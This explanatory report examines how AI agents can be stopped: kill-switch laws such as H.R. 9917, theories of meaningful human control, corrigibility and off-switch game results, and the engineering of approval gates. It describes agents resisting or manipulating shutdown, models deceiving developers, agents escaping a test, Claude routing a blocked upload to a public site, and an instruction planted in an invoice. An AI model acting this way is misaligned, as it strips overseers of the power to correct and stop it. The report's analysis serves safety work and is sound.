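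The laws also contain few rules on what happens after a stop. The 2026 Chinese measures require a provider that limits or stops a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records. No other law in the survey specifies what to preserve. None of the laws establishes who may return a stopped system to service, or on what evidence, a gap they share with the voluntary frameworks.

Outsiders gain little from these laws either. If the monitoring agent broke the EU Act's rules, an employee it had rated as unproductive could complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority would only have to take the complaint into account.

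### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, and the government relied on export controls when it acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Neither law gives the office that receives these reports the power to interrupt the model.

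A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and create a power to order them to do so. It would apply to companies that operate a covered AI system or a product that incorporates one, offer the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Companies that operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

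The company with the subscription agent would therefore have no obligations under the bill, although the developer of the underlying model might. Bhargava, a lawyer TechTarget interviewed, expects the revenue threshold to exclude everyday deployers. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change.

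Under the bill introduced by Reps. Lieu and Moran, the Secretary would require each covered company to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), lists throttling as a required ability, but under the bill's text the Secretary only has to consider requiring it, along with measures such as switching dependent operations to a backup.

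A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

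The Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident has occurred. The company must preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must verify this through an audit, inspection or other review. No law in Perez's survey requires such verification.

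The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey an order. Minor or technical violations that the company corrects within 30 days don't count.

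Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events in summer 2026, but the bill may not cover either. One was the government's action against Anthropic's models, when it disclosed no harm that would clearly meet any of the bill's four triggers. In the other, OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion still applies once agents escape the test.

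The bill sets no minimum harm for loss of control. Read literally, it would count as loss of control a covered agent's downgrading of one subscription in pursuit of a goal nobody had given it. Only the requirement that action be proportionate would then limit what the Secretary could order.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two weeks later, in an interview his office posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year. It was still in committee on September 15, when Scientific American published Hall's survey of experts' views, *What even is an AI kill switch?* It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

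### Other American proposals

Two other federal bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean, face the same deadline. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), an explainer that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published on November 12, 2026, links to both as recent proposals to require kill switches.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill, according to Kuang's CalMatters article *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

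That order asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers and described the idea as a duty on companies to develop an emergency shutoff. The November 18 recommendations went further, proposing that the state itself be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. California does not currently have this power, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

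The PAUSE Act, another California bill, did not become law. Unlike H.R. 9917, it addressed when a stopped system could resume. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the bill would have required a companion chatbot to stay silent until a human moderator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do.

### Government statements on human control

Some governments have endorsed human control without legislating for it. On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight.

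Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). None of these statements legally requires companies to build a way to stop AI or empowers officials to order a stop.

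### Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown

Giving the government power to order a shutdown is more contentious than requiring companies to be capable of one. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has floated mandatory kill switches. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question was about the capability, so the result doesn't measure support for government orders.

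One argument for the power is that companies may hesitate to stop a profitable system and wait for certainty while other people bear the risk. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told Hall that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and hurts its competitive position.

Another argument for a statute is that governments will intervene anyway, under laws written for other purposes. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June 2026. Anthropic contested that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, based on technical facts. The case for a statute is fairly strong when both a bill's sponsor and a company subject to such an order want one,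 though they may want different statutes.

Critics fear that the government could abuse H.R. 9917. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, described the bill as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the bill requires a covered incident, a proportionate response and court review. But the worry has some basis, because the bill defines loss of control broadly and a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled in its favor.

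Officials may also choose the wrong moment or the wrong target. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide whether a shutdown was warranted, possibly before they had all the information. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials need to know where an incident originates, how to stop it with the least disruption, who controls the means of doing so, and how to check that it worked. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary give orders only to covered companies, and by then the agent may be running on someone else's servers.

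A broad order would also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. If the Secretary shut down the model that the subscription agent runs on, the agent could stop halfway through moving a department's files, and every other customer's agent could stop mid-task too. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. When issuing an order, the Secretary must match the action to the nature and immediacy of the incident but has no express duty to weigh the damage the shutdown itself would do. This omission looks like a flaw that would be easy to correct.

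Another objection is that an order might not work. The German broadcaster DW notes that the government would still depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The fines partly address this, since a company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system and could owe $20 million a day for defying an order. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the problem of a model that resists being switched off, which fines would not solve. The bill treats such resistance as grounds for an order, but the company would still need a way to stop the model that the model could not disable.

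For agents, the duty to build in a way to stop them may matter more than the power to order a stop. In Perez's study of recorded AI incidents, the missing element was usually legal authority, but for agentic systems it was usually the technical capacity to stop. Perez still favors an emergency power and proposes that each order state its reasons, specify who can certify that the system may resume, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date or conditions for resuming, so a company that had repaired its model would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift the order.

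## What theory says human control needs

The laws and frameworks above require that people be able to stop or overrule AI systems. Philosophers have asked when someone with that power is really in control, and computer scientists have asked whether an agent pursuing a goal has any reason to let people use that power.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called on the British government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026) observes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the group only briefly explained what this would require. Diplomats discussing such weapons now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably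 because some states found the older phrase too political. Researchers have also applied the older phrase to medicine, driving and hiring.

The word "meaningful" matters because a person's presence is little evidence of control. A soldier can press the firing button without understanding what target the weapon has selected, and a finance manager can approve a cancellation without knowing what the software does.

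In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, the system's behavior and effects must be traceable to at least one person who designs or works with it and who properly understands it, both morally and technically.

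Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. The subscription agent responds to login counts. The manager's reason for cancelling a program is that nobody needs it, which usually but not always coincides with low login counts. If the agent cancels a program that the accountants open only in January, it has tracked the logins rather than the manager's reason. Tracing fails if the manager doesn't know that cancelling deletes records and the engineer who does know that doesn't know what finance keeps there. Neither condition includes a stop button, and a system with one can fail both.

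Because the two conditions are abstract, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that designers can work on.

| Property | What it requires | In the subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Designers state what the system ought to do as well as what it can do, and the agent stays inside that boundary | The agent may use login records to find idle licenses but not to rate employees |
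| Compatible representations | People and agent have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits | "Unused" means the same to the agent as to the accountants |
| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Nobody answers for what they lack the authority to change, or holds authority they are unable to use | If the manager answers for a bad cancellation, she can refuse it and has the time and information to judge it |
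| Explicit links to human decisions | Records connect each action to a person aware of being responsible for it | A log shows who approved each cancellation, or who set the rule that allowed it |

The third property rules out many arrangements that look like oversight. A driver whose car alerts them only at the last second has authority but not the ability to use it. A hiring manager who approves an AI system's recommendations without assessing the candidates is in the same position.

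The first property is the hardest to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and software can't measure most of what matters. They developed the four properties through discussion across several disciplines and illustrated them with two scenarios, so the properties are design proposals that still need testing.

### Control through limits set in advance

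Wood rejects the requirement that control be exercised live. Under that requirement, nobody could control an agent that works overnight. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) lists three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. "Denied autonomy" leaves every critical event to a person, much like an approval gate. "Supervised autonomy" has people monitor throughout and intervene when needed. Wood defends the third policy, "boxed autonomy", which confines the system to limits that a person fixes beforehand.

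Wood's main example is a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not tanks from bulldozers. Its user can limit it to areas without building sites or farms, or to use at night, and can set it to switch off after an hour. The user then controls the rules the weapon follows, although nobody controls the moment it fires. Some anti-missile defenses already work this way, so a definition of human control that required live control over every attack would rule them out too.

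The company could limit the subscription agent just as strictly. It might let the agent cancel at most five subscriptions a night, only for software that costs under $500 a month and that nobody has opened for a year, and give it passwords that expire at six in the morning.

Suppose, though, that a vendor changes its terms on Tuesday so that cancelling an account immediately deletes all stored records. That night the agent cancels the account without exceeding any of its limits. Wood discusses a similar case, in which a smart thermostat cools an office to keep its owner comfortable in a thick sweater, even though a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous. For Wood, the thermostat was under control throughout, and the owner failed in a duty by forgetting the colleague. Under the tracking condition, the thermostat was not under control, because it did not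 respond to the reason that mattered, the colleague's health.

Wood's answer is persuasive about blame when the owner could have foreseen the problem. It is weaker for the vendor's new terms, because Wood makes control depend on the user being able to reasonably foresee what the system will bring about, and the manager could not. The records are gone whoever is to blame. Limits, like a plan approved at the start of a run, cover only what someone thought of, and the rest needs live intervention. A soldier can't call back a grenade, but the company can add an approval gate for any account whose terms have changed since the manager set the rules.

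Wood makes a stronger case that live approval can be worse than good limits. People who defer to a machine's recommendations have handed over their judgment, even if they make every final choice themselves. By that standard, a manager who approves twelve cancellations without reading them has less control than one who sets careful limits and doesn't review each action. Wood also restricts the argument, excluding systems that keep learning in use and saying that responsible use requires narrow limits. An agent that can improvise with any tool on the company network would not qualify unless someone removed its access to most of them.

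### Four questions about any stop

These accounts concern the relation between a person and a system. For any stop, Perez asks four questions about the rules around that person and system: what people can interrupt, who may do it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows that the answers to these questions can differ widely within one case. Interruption was technically easy because Anthropic could cut off access, but the company and the government disagreed about who had the authority to order it. They also disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic replied that the bypass behind the order was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Perez considers the fourth question central to the dispute because the two sides disagreed about who should make the final decision on the model's safety.

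For an escalator, the last two questions are easy to answer because anyone can see the hazard. They are harder for the subscription agent, because an engineer can read its log, the manager knows the budget, and only an accountant knows about January. If the company's rules let only the manager intervene, the accountant has the decisive knowledge but can only email the manager.

Letting everyone stop the agent creates the opposite risk, which Perez also takes seriously, that someone will stop it without good reason and cause harm. A company could reasonably let any employee pause the agent but let only the manager end the run, because a mistaken pause delays the work by an hour, while ending the run by mistake may leave a transfer half-finished. Perez's questions don't require this arrangement, but they help reveal when a company has bought a stop button without deciding anything else about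 its use.

### Why an agent might resist

All of this assumes that the agent goes along with the person's decision. According to a long-standing argument, a capable agent might not. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, so an agent that chooses whatever best serves its goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent can have this reason without a survival instinct. If the subscription agent ranks outcomes only by money saved, it ranks a stopped run below a finished one.

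Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem a mathematical form in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents. They then tried to design a goal that would produce this behavior in a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button.

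The obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until somebody presses the shutdown button, and then a reward c for shutting down. The difficulty is choosing c. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10 and that there is a 50% chance of someone pressing the button. An agent that doesn't interfere has an expected reward of 5 + 0.5c. Suppose the agent can also mislead its supervisors, which cuts the chance of a press to 10% but lowers the value of finishing the job to 9. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c, so misleading them is the better option whenever c is below 7.75.

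Raising c creates the reverse problem. If the agent can give up 1 unit of reward to raise the chance of a press to 90%, it benefits from getting itself shut down whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to make people press the button. In this example, the safe range for c is 7.75 to 10.25, and it shrinks as manipulation requires the agent to give up less reward. If manipulation requires giving up none, only a c of exactly 10 works.

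At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent to the button. It then has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working or repair it if it breaks. Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't help much either, because the agent would still gain by searching for tricks that the wording of the penalties doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

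The proofs assume that programmers can define a safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They also assume that the agent maximizes the expected value of an explicit formula, and nobody writes such a formula into a language model. But developers do score runs when they train agents with rewards. If a completed job scores 10 and an interrupted one scores 0, they have in effect set c far too low. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model then behaves as the proofs imply.

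### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent gains by letting a person stop it if it aims to do what that person wants but is unsure what that is.

"The Off-Switch Game" models an agent with one possible action, whose value to a person is U. The agent doesn't know U but has beliefs about it. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. With only one action at stake, this works like an approval gate.

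Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U], so the best the agent can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). Suppose the person is a perfect judge, who allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The result is the larger of U and 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. An agent with a perfect judge therefore never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

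Suppose the subscription agent estimates that a cancellation has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, because somebody may need the software. Cancelling at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the manager blocks the bad cancellations.

A real manager makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the cancellation is good or bad, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. That beats acting at once only if e is below one third. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the manager must be for waiting to make sense. If the agent puts the chance of a good cancellation at 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the manager must err less than about 2% of the time. An agent that is certain of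 U has no reason to wait for anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

The same calculation applies to approval fatigue. If the manager approves everything unread, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The agent then gains nothing by asking, and any drawback to waiting would make acting at once the better choice. Later sections cover how often people who supervise agents make mistakes.

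Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that designing an agent to doubt itself more than the evidence warrants reduces the value it produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a fine balance, in which too much certainty weakens the agent's reason to defer and too much uncertainty makes it too inefficient to be useful.

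The result also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the AI each have private information, as when the agent has read the invoices and the accountant knows about January. In these cases, giving either side more information can make the AI wait more or less often, even under idealized assumptions. Showing the manager more of the agent's evidence may be a good idea, but it doesn't guarantee that a calculating agent will defer to her more.

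The theorem also depends heavily on two other assumptions. In the basic game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the agent aims at what the person wants. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help when the programmers have made a mistake in specifying how the agent should resolve it. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to build agents that treat a stop as evidence of their own error, but it doesn't establish that any current agent does so.

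### Learning from interruptions

An agent that has never reasoned about its off switch can still learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. By a simple calculation, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An agent trained on the company's subscriptions could similarly learn to favor the hours when the manager is not there to interrupt it.

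Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns, so that it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Both are standard learning methods that keep a running estimate of the reward each action leads to. Q-learning updates the estimate as if the agent will take its best available action next. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one that a person has forced on it, so the interruption affects the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to make Sarsa safely interruptible, by updating it with the action the agent would have chosen itself.

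The proofs for these two methods assume a correct reward, a finite set of situations that the agent can always get back to, and endless exploration. Because the agent must keep exploring, the button must sometimes fail, with its reliability rising toward 100% over time. Another proof covers an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. In that proof, the button's reliability at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so after a million steps about 7% of presses would still do nothing.

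Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly. This gap is large today because the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models is mostly of this kind. The theorem also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions during training, so it offers no guarantee about a trained model that reads in its instructions that someone plans to stop it.

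### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), Elliott Thornley describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind the first theorem. Five are familiar conditions on consistent choice, for example that the agent's preferences aren't circular and that it plans by working backward from what it would do later. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Together they imply that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it ranks what it expects without a press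 above what it expects after one, and will try to cause a press if its ranking is the opposite.

The other theorems concern what an agent would give up to manipulate the button. As Perez summarizes them, qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell options apart, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button even when this requires a large sacrifice. Thornley leaves open whether the actual losses from manipulation could always outweigh the gains. Engineers can increase those losses by denying the agent access to its own stop mechanism, so that it would have to give up a great deal to interfere with it.

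Thorstad disputes the sixth assumption. He argues that an agent could prefer to keep running and also prefer to comply once someone asks it to stop, just as a dog that would rather eat something disgusting drops it when told to. The request also gives the agent a reason to stop, because people who urgently want to stop a system probably know of something wrong. Thornley replies that it would be difficult to train an agent to be averse to manipulating its button. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

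The objection works well against the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe. It is less reassuring for the finance manager, who needs to be able to stop the agent without having to give a reason, over a matter that may seem trivial to it. An agent that complied only with emphatic warnings of disaster would not meet that need.

Another theorem is meant to connect such arguments to training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that produces the right behavior in training. Most of those goals favor carrying on when a new situation offers many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This objection seems right about today's models, which do apply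 what they have learned to new cases, but it doesn't show whether they have learned the right lesson about being stopped.

### Proposed solutions and their costs

Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, trained small agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well whether its run is short or long but doesn't prefer either length, so it has no reason to try to extend its run. In simple grid worlds where agents collect coins, the training worked almost perfectly.

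Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better. Given a choice between collecting 1 coin in a short run and 99 in a long one, an ordinary agent chooses the long run. The neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50 coins, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because the measure compares it only with the best possible run of the same length. The subscription agent would lose less if the company set the length of its runs. An agent collecting coins in a grid is also very different from a language model with access to company accounts.

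Perez describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to make being switched off the agent's main goal, then contain the agent so that it can't reach that goal. An agent too weak to break out would do its assigned work, while one strong enough to break out would shut itself down. This looks like the excessive shutdown reward that Soares and colleagues warned about, since an agent of moderate ability might try to provoke its supervisors into switching it off. The proposal also depends on developers not building anything stronger after the first such shutdown.

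Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start from the fact that a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty for disobeying an order to stop. According to Perez, they prove that no ordinary scale of value can make disobedience always impermissible. They propose ranking obedience strictly first, so that the agent compares options by task value only when the options are equally obedient. They add that the systems around the agent must be able to handle the move to a safe state. Otherwise, a perfectly obedient agent could still leave a file transfer half finished.

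## How a stop, a rejection and a change of course are built

The theory above concerns what an agent has reason to do when someone tries to stop it. Engineers can avoid part of that question because the harness carries out the model's actions, so a control in the harness or further out can work regardless of the model's preferences. The control still has to work when the approver is asleep and a file transfer is half done.

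### A pause, step by step

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide from a company that makes software for building agents, describes a common design for an approval gate. If the subscription agent used it, a cancellation would go through these steps:

1. The model requests the cancellation of a design program.
2. The harness checks the request against a policy before running anything. The policy can cover every use of a tool or only some uses, such as cancellations of software that costs over $500 a month.
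3. The harness saves the state of the run and suspends it.
4. The manager sees the name of the tool and the details of the request, and answers.
5. The harness loads the saved state and either runs the cancellation or skips it.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds that, before notifying the reviewer, the system should store the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences where the reviewer can open them. After the reviewer decides, the system should log who made the decision, what it was and when it was made.

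When an agent resumes, LangGraph, the LangChain software that handles the pause, reruns the whole step that contained the pause, according to LangChain, rather than continuing from the line of code where it stopped. If that step emailed the design department before asking the manager, the department gets the email twice. Developers should therefore put actions with lasting effects after the pause, or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing. Closing an account is idempotent, but paying a termination fee is not, because repeating it pays the fee twice.

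The facts behind a request may also change before it is approved. Suppose the agent proposes on Friday to cancel an unused program, a designer opens the program on Saturday, and the manager approves the cancellation on Monday, believing the program is still unused. LangChain advises developers to reread outside information, such as prices or policies, after a long pause and before acting. Asking the manager again whenever a fact on her approval screen has changed would be safer still.

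LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system blocks the action. On one AWS service, an agent loses its session after 15 minutes if the way it waits blocks its health checks.

Small mistakes in the surrounding code can stop a gate from working. LangGraph pauses a run by raising an exception, the signal that programs use for errors, so a general error handler can catch it and prevent the pause. A conditional policy can fail less obviously, because the harness checks the condition again when the run resumes. Suppose the gate covers software over $500 a month, the harness looks up the current price, and the vendor cuts it to $480 while the manager is deciding. The condition no longer applies, so the harness ignores her answer and cancels the subscription even if she rejected it. LangChain warns developers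 that the condition must give the same result both times. A company could find this fault by testing a rejection after a delay, but probably not by testing an approval.

### What a rejection tells the agent

When the manager rejects a cancellation, the tool doesn't run and the model receives a message, which she can write herself. If she doesn't, LangChain's software sends one stating that the tool did not run and that the model should not retry the same request unless the user asks. LangChain recommends a specific message for actions with lasting effects, because a bare refusal leaves it unclear whether the model should give up, ask a question or try something safer.

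The software also lets a person answer in place of a tool, which is useful when the agent has asked a question. The model receives this answer as a successful result. If the manager typed "leave this one alone" into that field, the subscription would stay active, but the model might report it as cancelled and count the savings.

The instruction not to retry is only text, and the model may ignore it. A gate on the cancelling tool would stop each new attempt, so the manager would get repeated requests but nothing would be cancelled. The gate would not stop an agent that tried to cancel by using another tool, such as email to the vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A separate check blocked the second attempt.

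That check is part of auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If an unattended run has no user to ask, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working, so it could spend the night looking for a way around the block. For a job like the subscription agent's, it seems better to end the run at the limit and leave a report for the morning.

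### Editing an action, revising a plan, taking over

The smallest change of course is to edit one action. The manager might keep the subscription but cut it from 50 licenses to 20. LangChain's software then sends the model a note that a reviewer replaced its request and that it should not issue the original again. Without that note, the model might try to correct the mismatch between its request for a full cancellation and the result. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a large one can lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times.

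In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, while the software normally blocks edits to the user's code. The user can then approve the plan, send it back with comments, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. When approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. One option turns on auto mode, and another has the user approve each edit.

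xAI offers a similar mode, in which users can comment on particular lines of a plan. Its settings for automatic approval do not skip the plan review, which is a sensible default because a plan is short and comes before any damage. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although some rejections are probably just requests for a better draft.

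A person can also take over the task. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption from takeover. Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while in takeover the user works directly in the agent's environment or performs some of its steps. The manager could take over the agent's browser and negotiate a subscription downgrade on the vendor's page. Handing the task back is harder than taking it over, because the agent's list would still show that subscription as due for cancellation. The agent would have to reread the account before continuing, as it would after a long pause.

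### Why the controls must lie outside the agent's reasoning

A manager might tell the agent in conversation never to touch the legal department's software. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model enforces such boundaries, but it rereads them from the transcript at each check. The software condenses the transcript when a session grows long, and the message that set the boundary may be lost. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which is stored in the settings and applies in every mode.

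Text from outside is another danger, because a vendor could hide a sentence in an invoice saying that cancellations of rival products are routine and need no review. AWS therefore says that a language model exposed to such content should not make the final decision about which actions are risky, and it uses fixed rules for that instead. Anthropic does use a model, but Claude Code removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, before sending material to that model for review. This blocks the most direct route for a planted instruction.

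An agent that can operate a computer may also be able to operate its own controls. Claude Code's default rules block the agent from sending keystrokes to its own window, because those keystrokes could change its permissions. They also block it from launching another agent that runs without approval or isolation.

Fixed rules also have gaps. Some match the text of a command, and an agent can sometimes write the same command in a form that no rule covers. Withdrawing the vendor's password is more reliable, because the agent cannot get it back by rewording a command.

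### What a stop has to reach

Ending the agent's program can leave scheduled cancellations and subagents in place. It can also leave behind passwords that still work for anything with a copy, and requests that vendors have accepted but not yet carried out.

A complete stop has to deal with all of these, and the order matters. If the company withdrew every password at once, it would block the midnight cancellations but also freeze the file transfer halfway. It would do better to withdraw the right to cancel first, then clear the schedule and stop the subagents. It would let the transfer reach a safe point before ending its access. Finally, someone should check the vendors' pages, because the agent's log may not show what the vendors did.

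Designers must also decide what happens to the step in progress. Feng and colleagues say the options include aborting at once and finishing the current step, and treat the choice as an open design problem. CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint使用手册*, a manual for the agent framework Eino, describes a compromise. When something outside the run interrupts it, Eino waits for current tasks to finish. A developer can set a maximum wait, after which Eino forces the interruption and reruns the unfinished tasks on resuming. Resuming after a forced stop can therefore repeat an action that took effect before its task finished.

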